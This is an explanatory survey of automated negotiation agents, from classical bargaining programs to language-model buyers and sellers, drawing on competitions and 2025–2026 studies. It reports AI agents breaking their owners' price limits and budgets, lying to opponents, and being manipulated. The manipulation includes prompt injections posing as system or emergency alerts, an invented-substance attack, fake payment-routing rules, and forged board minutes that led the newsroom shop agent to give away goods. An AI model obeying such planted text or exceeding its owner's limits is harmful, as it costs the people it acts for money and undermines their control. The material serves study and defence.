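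A more extreme opening helps in the same way. If the slow seller opens at 160 instead of 110, a slow buyer pays 86.7 instead of 80. But the deal then takes 8.6 rounds, so if the buyer gives up after eight, the seller gets nothing. High openings and patience therefore help under this rule as long as the other side doesn't leave.

### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which began in 2010, researchers entered programs that bargained in pairs, against a deadline, over several issues at once, such as a laptop's brand, hard disk and monitor. Each program received its own valuation of every combination but not its rival's, and both scored nothing if time ran out.

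According to *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time Sensitive Domains*, many entrants conceded gradually over time, much as Boulware and Conceder agents do. HardHeaded, which won in 2011, conceded little until late in the negotiation.

The winners also learned from their rivals' offers. Agent K, the 2010 winner, used them to estimate the best deal it could still get, and didn't hold out for more. HardHeaded tracked which features kept appearing in its rival's offers. When several packages were about equally good for itself, it proposed the one that was probably best for its rival. This made a deal more likely and barely reduced HardHeaded's own payoff.

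Conceding slowly was also risky, because two stubborn programs could run out of time and both score zero. Programs therefore needed a good rule for when to accept an offer. An obvious rule is to accept any offer at least as good as the one the program would make next, but a program that concedes slowly may still be asking for too much near the deadline. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, a study prompted by the competition, compared existing acceptance rules and proposed new ones that did better. In one approach, the program also accepts an offer in the last moments if it is unlikely to receive a better one in the time left.

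### Five language models and 600 listings

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) compares in detail how language models haggle over prices. Five models negotiated over 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon. Every model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which gave 25 pairings and 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the products, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. For the other 200, at least one side would lose money on any deal.

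Bergemann and colleagues kept binding offers separate from messages, because in free conversation it is often unclear whether a remark like "I could see $900 working" is an offer. An agent used one tool to propose a price, another to accept or reject an offer, and a third to send the other side any message it liked. It could also look up past prices or quit. The seller posted the first price, and the agents had ten rounds.

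In one example, a buyer would pay up to $1,200 for a used laptop and the seller would accept as little as $900. The seller asks $1,400, the buyer offers $950, the seller comes down to $1,150, and they settle on $1,050. Each side gains $150, half of the $300 surplus.

The table shows the results for the 400 cases where a good deal was possible. Shares of the surplus cover completed deals only.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as buyer | Deals as seller | Seller's opening price ÷ its minimum |
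|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% | 2.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 94.4% | 92.1% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% | 2.14 |

OpenAI's o3 got the most surplus and the most deals in both roles. With the laptop, its average opening would have been about $2,700.

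This result resembles earlier findings about eBay that Bergemann and colleagues cite. In more than 25 million human negotiations there, patient buyers paid less. In 2022 Etan Green and Barry Plunkett trained neural networks on eBay's bargaining records, and their agents beat human buyers by opening more aggressively and haggling longer.

### Two ways to get a high price

As a seller, o3 opened very high but then gave up an average of 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other seller, so it was not a Boulware agent. At that rate, its price would fall from 3.04 to about 1.92 times its minimum after one round, slightly below where the other sellers began. The high opening therefore added only about one round of concessions.

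Under the classical formula, such a short delay should be worth little. The opening may have worked mainly through *anchoring*, the tendency to treat the first number mentioned as a guide to what is reasonable. Psychologists have found that opening offers predict final prices among people too. But the five models differ in many ways besides their openings, so testing this explanation would require making o3 open at twice its minimum and seeing whether its advantage disappears.

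Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to the classical pattern. Its opening offers as a seller were ordinary, but it conceded only 43% of its margin per round and kept negotiating for about seven rounds. It got nearly as much of the surplus as o3 did, but its slow concession led it to complete the fewest deals of any seller, a tradeoff that ANAC entrants also faced.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, conceded fastest and completed the fewest deals. In each round it used up 67% of its remaining room to raise its offer. After three rounds it would have had almost no room left and would then have had to pay close to its limit or leave, which may be why it completed so few deals.

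All the models had the same prompt, which advised them to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions. The experiment therefore shows how well each model used this advice, not whether it would have found the strategy by itself.

### Deals that break an agent's own limit

When a good deal was possible, the models broke their own limits less than 1% of the time. The impossible cases were harder. The prompt banned deals at a loss and required the agent to check each price against its limit, but some sellers still gave way, especially when o3 was the buyer:

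| Seller facing o3 | Sales below the seller's minimum, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 |
| o3 | 0 |

No other buyer model caused such losses in more than 0.4% of cases on average. An agent that bargains hard can evidently push a weak seller past its limit, which a time-dependent rule would never allow.

Bergemann and colleagues suspect that the models' original training causes this, because it rewards fluent and agreeable text. Their training experiment offers some evidence. They first trained two small open models, Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate transcripts of a stronger model. The models then practised against GPT-4.1 and earned a reward for the surplus they got. Neither walking away nor making a deal at a loss earned a surplus reward, so the reward gave a model no reason to prefer walking away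 from a losing deal.

Against OpenAI's o3-mini, the 8-billion-parameter model sold at a loss in 0.25% of impossible cases after imitation and 6.5% after practice. Rewarding a model only for closing deals can teach it to agree to bad ones. However, the larger model never sold at a loss in more than 0.25% of cases, and the smaller one had done so in 4% before any of this training.

Imitation can also make an agent hold out too much. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the 14-billion-parameter model raised its share of the surplus in completed deals from 39% to 58%, but its deal rate fell from 97% to 49%. Counting failed negotiations, its share of the available surplus fell from 38% to 29%.

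### Warm and dominant prompts

A competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in February 2025 reversed this design, using one model and many prompts. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that it produced more than 180,000 negotiations. An earlier paper by the organisers, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), covers about 120,000 of them and explains the method.

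The organisers recruited 253 people, many with experience in negotiation or computer science. Each wrote a prompt for an agent, tried it out and revised it. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini and negotiated with one another in three settings: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Price was the only issue in the chair sale, but the other two settings had several, so agents could create extra value by trading a concession on one issue for a gain on another.

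Another language model, GPT-4.5, then scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). Vaccaro and colleagues estimated how the two scores related to the outcomes.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | Higher | No significant difference |
| Own gain in a completed deal | Lower | Higher |
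| Joint gain in a completed deal, with several issues | No significant difference | Lower |

Warm agents earned more points overall in the rental and job negotiations because their extra deals outweighed the worse terms. The paper reports no overall gain in the negotiation over the chair. Walsh adds that aggressive agents were more likely to reach deadlock, although the earlier paper links failed deals to a lack of warmth rather than to dominance. Warmth and dominance are separate traits, so an agent can be friendly while making high demands.

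The overall winner seems to have managed this. Its prompt instructed it to work out its goals, price range, walk-away point and the other side's priorities before making any offer. It completed 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for its own gain and the 97th for how positively its counterparts rated it. Another agent claimed even more value by planting instructions that made its counterparts reveal their positions, a tactic with no close equivalent in bargaining between people.

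These results don't prove that warmth causes deals, because the participants chose their own wording, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other respects. The counterparts also all ran on GPT-4o mini, so the finding may partly reflect how this one model responds to warmth. Jared Curhan, who studies negotiation at MIT and helped run the competition, expects warmth to matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal.

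### When one side has the weaker agent

Sellers and buyers choose their agents separately, so one side will often have a better agent. *The Automated but Risky Game* measured what this costs the other side, using nine models and 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and they could negotiate for up to 30 rounds.

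When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. When the old GPT-3.5 bought from DeepSeek-R1, it got only 3.0% and paid about 2% more in total. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the discount rose to 17.4% and the buyer's average payment fell by 14%.

The second figure is a 14% fall in the price the buyer paid. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes it as a loss of profit, but the loss of profit must be larger. If the wholesale cost is 70% of the retail price, a drop from 94% of retail to 83% cuts the seller's profit nearly in half. The averages come from only 39 negotiations per pairing, and they are in dollars, so expensive properties dominate them.

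Some buyer agents also exceeded their budgets. In an example from Stanford HAI, a person wants to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000, and the agent negotiates a discount and buys it for $900. GPT-3.5 overspent in 6% of cases, Qwen2.5-7B in 12%, and o3 and GPT-4.1 in 2 to 3%. Overspending occurred only when the budget was below the retail price. In some of those cases the budget was also below the wholesale cost, so the agent should have ended the negotiation without buying.

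When the budget was generous, many agents stopped haggling as soon as the price fell within it. The average discount fell by almost nine percentage points from the budget at which agents bargained most to the one at which they bargained least. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price.

Classical agents also pay more when their limit is higher. In the earlier example, raising the slow buyer's limit from 100 to 120 raises the price it pays the slow seller from 80 to 85, because the formula moves every offer towards the limit. The programmer can see this in the formula and cap the limit at the retail price. But the user of a language-model agent may not expect the budget to change how hard the agent bargains, since the instructions ask for the lowest possible price whatever the budget.

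In this study, o3 again got the best prices in both roles, but its deal rate was below average at every budget level. GPT-4.1 earned the highest total profit as a seller because it combined good prices with more sales. Bergemann's prompt and tools may have helped o3 close deals, so the combination of high prices and high deal rates it achieved there is not yet a general finding.

### Language models against business students

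Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with MBA students at an elite American business school who had just taken a negotiation course. In one exercise, the students were selling a property and GPT-5 was buying it. They negotiated only over price and had six rounds. In a balanced sample of 68 completed deals, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus. Because GPT-5 was always the buyer, the exercise can't fully separate its skill from any advantage of that role.

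The students did better in a job negotiation with seven issues, for which they had also received coaching. They got 53.8% of the surplus in 40 deals, but the difference from GPT-5 was not statistically significant. About 92% of completed sessions in both exercises ended in a deal.

Negotiations over several issues also show how well two agents cooperate. In another job exercise, Zhu and colleagues measured the total value that each pair created. Pairs of students scored 0.87, pairs of GPT-5 agents 0.96 and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 0.80. When the researchers added steps in which the agent tracked what the other side wanted and planned its next move, Claude's score rose to 0.90 and no model did significantly worse than the students.

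*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* reports that giving language-model agents their partner's preferences did not reliably get them better deals, even though the agents described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning. HardHeaded's estimate of its rival's preferences was much cruder, but the program used it to choose every offer.

PieArena also found agreements that were worse than no deal. Four of the 13 models that Zhu and colleagues studied, not including GPT-5, accepted such terms in roughly 2 to 5% of cases. The problem is probably more common among models in general, because they had selected the 13 partly for reliably walking away when no good deal was possible. The models lied more often when they haggled over a single price, and those that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share.

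### Choosing an agent when others choose too

A tournament ranking shows how well an agent does against the other entrants, but not whether people would keep using it once their rivals had changed agents. The TAC researchers therefore looked for mixes of strategies in which nobody could gain by switching. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, applies this approach to language models. Michael Wellman worked on both this paper and the TAC studies.

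Their agents divide a set of items that each side values differently. The method has four steps:

1. Treat each combination of model and prompt as one strategy.
2. Let the strategies negotiate with each other and record the average payoffs.
3. Find the equilibria of the resulting game, and measure each strategy's regret, meaning how much a user could gain by switching to the best alternative.
4. Repeat the calculation with random resamples of the negotiations, to see which conclusions could be due to chance.

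Smithline and colleagues tested nine language-model variants alongside simple rules and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. Tough, a simple, rigid classical tactic, exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. More strategic advice in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes.

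The same reasoning applies to Bergemann's results. For three of the five models, the table shows each pairing's deal rate multiplied separately by the buyer's and the seller's share of the surplus.

| | Seller: o3 | Seller: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seller: DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer: o3** | 32% / 67% | 33% / 66% | 59% / 37% |
| **Buyer: Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 28% / 70% | 35% / 61% | 55% / 39% |
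| **Buyer: DeepSeek-V3** | 21% / 71% | 23% / 64% | 47% / 50% |

Suppose both sides start with DeepSeek-V3. The buyer can raise its payoff from 47% to 59% by switching to o3, and the seller can then raise its own from 37% to 67% by doing the same. Neither gains by switching again, even to one of the two models left out of the table, so both using o3 is an equilibrium. Against an o3 buyer, however, the seller does only one percentage point better with o3 than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could be chance.

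Buyers end up with 32% instead of 47%, although each of their choices was sensible. In the IBM market, all the sellers lost when everyone adopted the myoptimal rule. Here the sellers gain, and two o3 agents complete slightly more deals than two DeepSeek agents, so better bargaining mainly moves money from buyers to sellers. The result may depend on Bergemann's rule that the seller names the first price.

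### Old advice and new failures

The advice to open high and be patient holds for language models, at least when price is the only issue, but the reasons may be partly different. A high opening may change the price a language model treats as fair, while a classical buyer on a fixed schedule doesn't react to it. Patience helps classical agents because the other side's offer improves over time. Language models lose nothing real by waiting in these experiments, so something else must explain why they sometimes concede early.

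Agreeableness is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared language models with Bayesian agents, which calculate their offers from statistical estimates. The Bayesian agents got the most surplus with aggressive proposals that others often rejected, while the language models made concessions that others usually accepted. These concessions could come from a habit of pleasing the other side, but they could also come from avoiding the risk of losing the deal. Comparing a model before and after its training as a helpful assistant would help distinguish these explanations.

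When offers are separate from messages, ordinary software can prevent deals at a loss by checking each acceptance against the owner's limit and blocking any that is worse, as the rules of the sealed double auction did. This check would have prevented all 23 of GPT-4.1's losing sales to o3. It requires the limit to be an exact number, and it does not stop an agent from conceding too quickly within that limit.

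A developer could let a concession schedule set the prices and use the language model only to write the messages. Bergemann and colleagues note that He He and three co-authors built a haggling program with a similar division of labour in 2018. A buyer built this way could not be talked into paying more than its schedule allows. But an opponent that recognised the schedule could wait for the last round, when the buyer offers its limit.

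## Persuasion in natural language

A buyer that follows a fixed concession schedule reacts only to prices. People who bargain also give reasons and make promises and threats. Researchers built programs that could do some of this long before language models existed, but those programs responded only to the types of argument their designers had written rules for. A language-model agent can respond to anything a seller writes, including new instructions.

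### Arguments in a formal language

In *argumentation-based negotiation*, agents try to persuade one another with arguments. An early example was PERSUADER, a program for labour negotiations. *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation* (Sycara, 1990) describes how the program modelled the way arguments change negotiators' beliefs and behaviour. *Reaching agreements through argumentation* (Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, 1998) went further by representing each agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and goals in formal logic. Its agents used types of argument taken from human negotiation.

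In such systems, threats, promises of reward and appeals were different types of message, each with conditions for sending it and rules for its effect. Suppose a supplier asks $100 for a part, and the buyer offers $90 and threatens to take its future orders elsewhere. The supplier's program looks up the profit it expects from those orders ($30) and the chance that the buyer means it (50%). Refusing would cost $15 on average and accepting would cost $10, so the program accepts.

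A threat could therefore get an agent to take an offer it would otherwise have refused, and some arguments could change an agent's goals. Both worked only through rules the designer had provided. If the buyer had written that the supplier's late founder was famous for his generosity, the program would have had no rule for that message and would have kept its price.

The two sides also needed a shared vocabulary. According to *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), FIPA ACL, a common standard for agents' messages, defined no terms for the goods or issues under negotiation and left each agent to interpret the content. Kraus and colleagues demonstrated their agent in Blocks World, a toy problem about moving blocks that needs very few terms.

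### One model reads everything

A language-model agent needs no list of permitted arguments. The user's request, the developer's rules, the product descriptions and the seller's messages all reach the model as text, and the same trained parameters process all of it. Developers train models to give a user's instructions more weight than text returned by a tool such as a search, but this is a learned tendency, not a barrier like the one between a TAC agent's bidding code and the prices it received.

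A seller's words can change an agent's goal as well as its beliefs about a product. In a task from *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, an agent had to buy an item of sportswear cheaply, and the cheapest options cost about $14. The attack added text to the search results and product pages that praised premium products as longer-lasting and the choice of athletes. The agent paid $49.99, or 3.6 times the lowest price.

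The claim that a product lasts longer is information that would justify a higher price for some shoppers, but this shopper had asked for a cheap product. The agent acted as if the shopper had asked for quality. Across such tasks, agents chose close to the cheapest option without the planted text, and the text moved them to options two to three times as expensive.

*Prompt injection* is a more direct way to change an agent's goal. The attacker places text where the agent will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction.

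### False credentials and false alarms

*Magentic Marketplace* tested both persuasion and prompt injection in its simulated market of restaurants and contractors. A business added one of five kinds of manipulative text to its description:

- awards and certificates it did not have;
- invented reviews and customer numbers;
- warnings that customers of nearby competitors risked harm;
- a basic prompt injection, which posed as a system instruction to choose this business;
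- a strong prompt injection, which posed as an emergency alert about the competitors.

A control version of the description was honest. The researchers then measured how many payments the business received, out of a possible three.

| Model | False credentials, invented reviews, fear | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
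| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Strong version: 1.6 payments out of 3 with restaurants |
| GPT-4o | More payments | Often all payments |
| gpt-oss-20b | More payments, especially for credentials and reviews | Often all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially for credentials and reviews | Often all payments |

Qwen3-14b also paid manipulative businesses very little, but only because it seldom managed to pay anyone.

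The researchers conclude that frontier models resist manipulation well. However, the attacks they tested were fixed, fairly crude texts that used capital letters and sudden announcements. A real seller could keep rewriting its description until it worked.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate agents built on 13 models. All the models proved vulnerable. The competition used 41 scenarios, including online shopping, office work and programming, and an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer to the user didn't reveal this. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation in advance, which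 a seller normally can't, so sellers would probably succeed less often.

Newer models differ even more. In browsing tests from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks that planted text in the content an agent read succeeded in 62.2% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 42.9% against GPT-5.4 and none against Claude Opus 4.6. Instructions hidden in product reviews worked notably less often than those hidden elsewhere.

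### What one sentence is worth

Although most sellers won't pose as a system administrator, nearly all will write a flattering product description. Buecheler and colleagues measured the value of such claims by adding a sentence to the description of one of two matched products, using the same method they had used to value first place in a list. The table gives the percentage price increase that cancelled out the sentence's effect for headphones.

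| Sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 13.4 |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 15.1 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | 22.3 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 0 |

The first claim lets a seller charge GPT-4o about $17 more for a $130 pair of headphones. It would not have affected a shopbot that compared prices.

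Claude Sonnet's low figures partly reflect its strong sensitivity to price. At equal prices it usually chose the product with the expert recommendation, but it switched when that product cost slightly more. It tended to avoid the product with the low-stock claim, choosing it in only 19% of trials at equal prices.

A preference for popular or recommended products isn't necessarily a mistake, since they may be better. GPT-4o also gave more weight to relevant recommendations. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth 1.9%, while one from suitable experts was worth 21.6%. An empty claim was worth only 1.1%, which fits Shahidi and colleagues' forecast that agents would resist uninformative advertising.

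The effect in the last row of the table is harder to justify, because the two product descriptions stated the same fact. One worded it positively, while the other said that one buyer in ten returned the product. GPT-4o would still pay 22.3% more for the product with the positive wording, although it made no difference whether a number appeared as a percentage or a fraction.

Sellers' own agents may produce such claims without being asked. *Toolflation* (2026) finds that seller agents distort markets for software tools by spontaneously tailoring tool descriptions to AI readers. Sellers' gains from this may not last once they all do it. Buecheler and colleagues cite a study of search assistants in which recommendation rates fell for all products as more sellers planted manipulative text, much as the TAC agents' profits fell when all of them bought on day 0.

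### An attack that uses the agent's caution

Resistance to planted instructions doesn't guarantee resistance to planted information. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, tested an attack that contains no instruction at all:

1. A listing states that the product is free of a certain substance. This is true, because the attacker invented the substance.
2. The agent doesn't know the substance and looks it up.
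3. The search returns pages, also written by the attacker, that link the substance to disease.
4. To protect the user, the agent ranks the product above competitors whose listings don't mention the substance.

Davidson and colleagues tested this on eight commercial models that ranked items in a list. Each list had seven beauty products, supplements, job advertisements or rental homes. When the false information arrived as a search result, the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the attacker's item higher in most categories. The false information had little or no such effect on GPT-5.4, which mostly ignored it or treated it as awkward advertising copy.

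In the browsing tests, Claude had resisted every planted instruction and GPT-5.4 had followed many, so their ranking reversed between the two studies. Gemini models were vulnerable in both. The studies used different versions of Claude, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but a more likely reason for the reversal is that training a model to refuse strangers' instructions doesn't protect it against an attack that relies on its care for its user. The Claude models were also among the most likely to look up the substance.

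When Davidson and colleagues asked the models directly whether the substance and the story about it were real, most recognised them as invented almost every time. But while ranking products, the models hardly ever raised the possibility of manipulation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 described the search result as fabricated and moved the product up anyway.

A rule to distrust every unfamiliar term would not work well, because models also fail to recognise real concepts that are new. The models scored between 0.56 and 0.71 at telling invented concepts from real ones that had appeared since February 2026, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

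The researchers supplied the search result themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could get such pages into an agent's search results. They expect it to be fairly easy, since no other page would compete in a search for an invented word.

### The newsroom shop

People have also talked agents into bad decisions. In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a small shop in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where an agent named Claudius managed stock, prices and customer messages. Joanna Stern, the journalist who filled the shelves, describes what happened in an article that also appeared in the Greek newspaper To Vima.

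The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the same model that ran Anthropic's office shop. It kept to its rules while only a few people were in the chat, but began breaking them after nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another cited a nonexistent company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

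The second version used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added another agent as chief executive to supervise Claudius. For a while Claudius refused discounts and special requests. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet past came back with a forged company document and fake minutes of a board meeting. According to these, the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to the chief executive, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

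Sonnet 4.5 is also the model that resisted every manipulation in Magentic Marketplace. Several differences between the two settings could explain the contrast. The journalists had days to adapt their arguments, and Anthropic's Logan Graham told Stern that the shop's model had fewer guardrails than the public one. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suspect that the long message history made the agent lose track of its goals. The forgeries also concerned who was entitled to give Claudius orders, unlike a restaurant's boast about an award.

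Anthropic made similar changes in its own office shops, and its account shows more clearly which ones helped. The most useful was a procedure that required Claudius to check costs and delivery times with its research tools before quoting a price. The chief executive agent was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and so had similar blind spots. A second agent is a weak check on the first if the same arguments persuade both.

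Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful, which makes the shopkeeper act like a friend who wants to be nice. The later Claude models that refused customers' refunds in Vending-Bench clearly didn't have this problem there. But a simulated customer with a complaint is much easier to resist than a newsroom with time to experiment.

### Old exploits and new ones

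Classical agents were also open to manipulation. Shops got to the top of Pricewatch by lowering their listed prices and raising their shipping charges, and Deep Maize tied up TAC suppliers with an order it didn't want. In both cases, the designers had trusted an input that other traders controlled. A product description is another such input, so language-model agents that trust it are open to the same kind of manipulation.

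A persuasive text may work on every agent built on the same model, while the old weaknesses were each specific to one program. Even so, a weakness in one program could affect many people, as Pricewatch's affected everyone who searched there. Agent purchases are concentrated in a few products, such as Meta's Muse, and this creates the same kind of exposure.

The competition provides better evidence for the second half. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on each of the others. One template, with small changes in wording, worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios. Deep Maize's blocking order, by contrast, would not have worked on Pricewatch.

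However, attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks also often failed when repeated on the same model they had originally fooled. For the Claude and GPT models, repeats succeeded 50% of the time or somewhat more. A seller therefore can't count on one text working on every agent, but would still gain a great deal if it worked on half of the agents that read the listing.

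Attackers can also prepare more easily than the TAC teams, who had to work out their rivals' strategies from the logs of earlier games. A seller can often rent the model behind a shopping agent and privately test hundreds of descriptions before publishing the best one.

The more important difference may be how much an exploit can achieve. A shop that tricked Pricewatch rose to the top of the list but couldn't make Pricewatch look for a different product, whereas the journalists got Claudius to abandon the purpose of the business. Exploits of language models are also harder to fix. Pricewatch could stop that trick by adding shipping to the price it sorted by, but a developer who trains a model to reject one forged document can't be sure that it will reject the next.

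### Keeping offers apart from conversation

One proposed defence is to separate binding offers from free text so that ordinary software can check each price against the owner's limit. Bergemann and colleagues separated the two in their bargaining experiment.

This separation doesn't stop the text from influencing which offer the agent accepts. Magentic Marketplace already had separate message types for conversation, order proposals and payments, and GPT-4o still sent its payments to businesses with manipulative descriptions. The payments were valid and the proposals were clear, but the manipulation had affected which proposal the agent chose.

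Structure may not even protect the payment. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) documents 33 weaknesses in three deployed platforms. In one attack, the description of a payment service included a fake compliance rule about where to send the money. Agents built on several widely used models followed the rule and paid the attacker. The transaction had valid signatures and a normal record because the agent had authorised it. Anthropic's small Claude 3 Haiku detected the attack and refused.

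The platform could have prevented this by taking the payee's account from its own register instead of letting the model fill it in. The newsroom shop could have used a similar safeguard. Phase two of Anthropic's project gave Claudius a constant view of what it had paid for each item, but nothing stopped it from charging less. A price floor in the payment software would have prevented that even if Claudius believed the forged minutes. The owner would still need a way to change the floor, such as an account that customers can't use. Requiring a login would have shown whether an instruction came from the board, which Claudius had to judge from the content of a document.

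Such limits protect against the worst outcomes, but a buyer's agent can still overpay or choose badly within them. Platforms could forbid text designed to steer agents. Davidson and colleagues found that all 15 platforms whose rules they reviewed ban false claims about a seller's own product, but none has a rule that protects an agent reading the listing. They recommend a rule against steering text but admit it would be expensive to enforce, and they hope spot checks would deter some sellers.

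Dziemian and colleagues favour redesigning the agent so that untrusted text can't reach the part that decides what to do. In the restaurant market, one model could read each restaurant's description and fill in a form with its dishes, its prices and whether it has outdoor seating. An ordinary program would then choose the cheapest restaurant that meets the request. An invented award would have no effect, because the form has no field for it. A false alarm about competitors would also have no effect, provided the model filled in each form only from that restaurant's own text. A restaurant could still lie about its seating, and a prompt injection could still put a wrong value in a field, but neither could give the agent a new goal.

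With this protection, the agent can again consider only what its designer provided for, like the programs of the 1990s. This limitation matters little when buying a memory module but more when hiring a contractor, because a useful answer about how the contractor would deal with a damp wall may not fit any field on the form.

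## Agents that act on a loosely worded mandate

Fixed forms protect an agent from manipulation, but they also restrict what its owner can ask for. Users of Kasbah, the 1996 MIT marketplace, could instruct their agents only by filling in a few boxes on a form. The owner of a language-model agent can instead explain in conversation what they want to sell, what they might like to buy and how the agent should behave.

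A conversation can cover goods and requests that no form provides for. But the owner seldom says exactly what they want in one, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the agent made a good deal.

### Kasbah's form

Chavez and Maes describe six settings for a selling agent in *Kasbah*. The seller entered a date to sell by, a desired price and a lowest acceptable price, and chose a linear, quadratic or cubic curve for lowering the price over time. The last two settings determined whether the agent needed the user's approval before closing a deal and whether it sent an email after reaching one. Buyers filled in a corresponding form, with a highest acceptable price instead of a lowest.

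The curves work like the concession rule for bargaining agents, with exponents of 1, 2 and 3. Halfway through the available time, a seller who wants 100 but would accept 50 asks for 75, 87.50 or 93.75, respectively.

The user also described the item as a list of features. The prototype traded playing cards, so the features were rank and suit, and any other kind of good would have needed its own form. The agents could ask one another only what the item was, what the current price was, and whether the other agent accepted an offer.

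In one example, a seller offers the ace of spades at 100 and will go down to 50. One buyer wants any ace and will raise its price from 50 to 85, while another wants any spade and will go from 70 to 110. All three use the linear curve. The seller and the first buyer have just under four minutes, and the second buyer has just under five. If prices move smoothly and a trade happens as soon as the seller's price meets a buyer's, the second buyer gets the card after about 83 seconds for about 82.

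Anyone with the three forms can check this deal. The seller got 32 more than its minimum, the buyer paid 28 less than its maximum, and the card went to the buyer who would have paid more for it.

### Sixty-nine employees and their belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents took their instructions from interviews. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into a prompt for each person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's Slack for a week without consulting their owners.

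Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, powered every agent in two of them. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned only at the end which version was real. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 from more than 500 listings. The owners then exchanged the goods.

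Several of the deals would not have fitted Kasbah's form. One employee offered a free day with her dog, and another employee's agent accepted. An agent looking for a bicycle said it might add paintings and Halloween decorations to its payment. Another agent, allowed to buy itself a present for under $5, chose 19 ping-pong balls. Kasbah's agents could not propose swaps, and its designers would have had to add a new category before anyone could offer a day with a dog.

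The agents also followed unusual instructions about style. The bicycle buyer had asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout the negotiation. In its first post, it told every seller that it had up to $100 to spend. A Kasbah agent would have revealed its current offer but not its limit.

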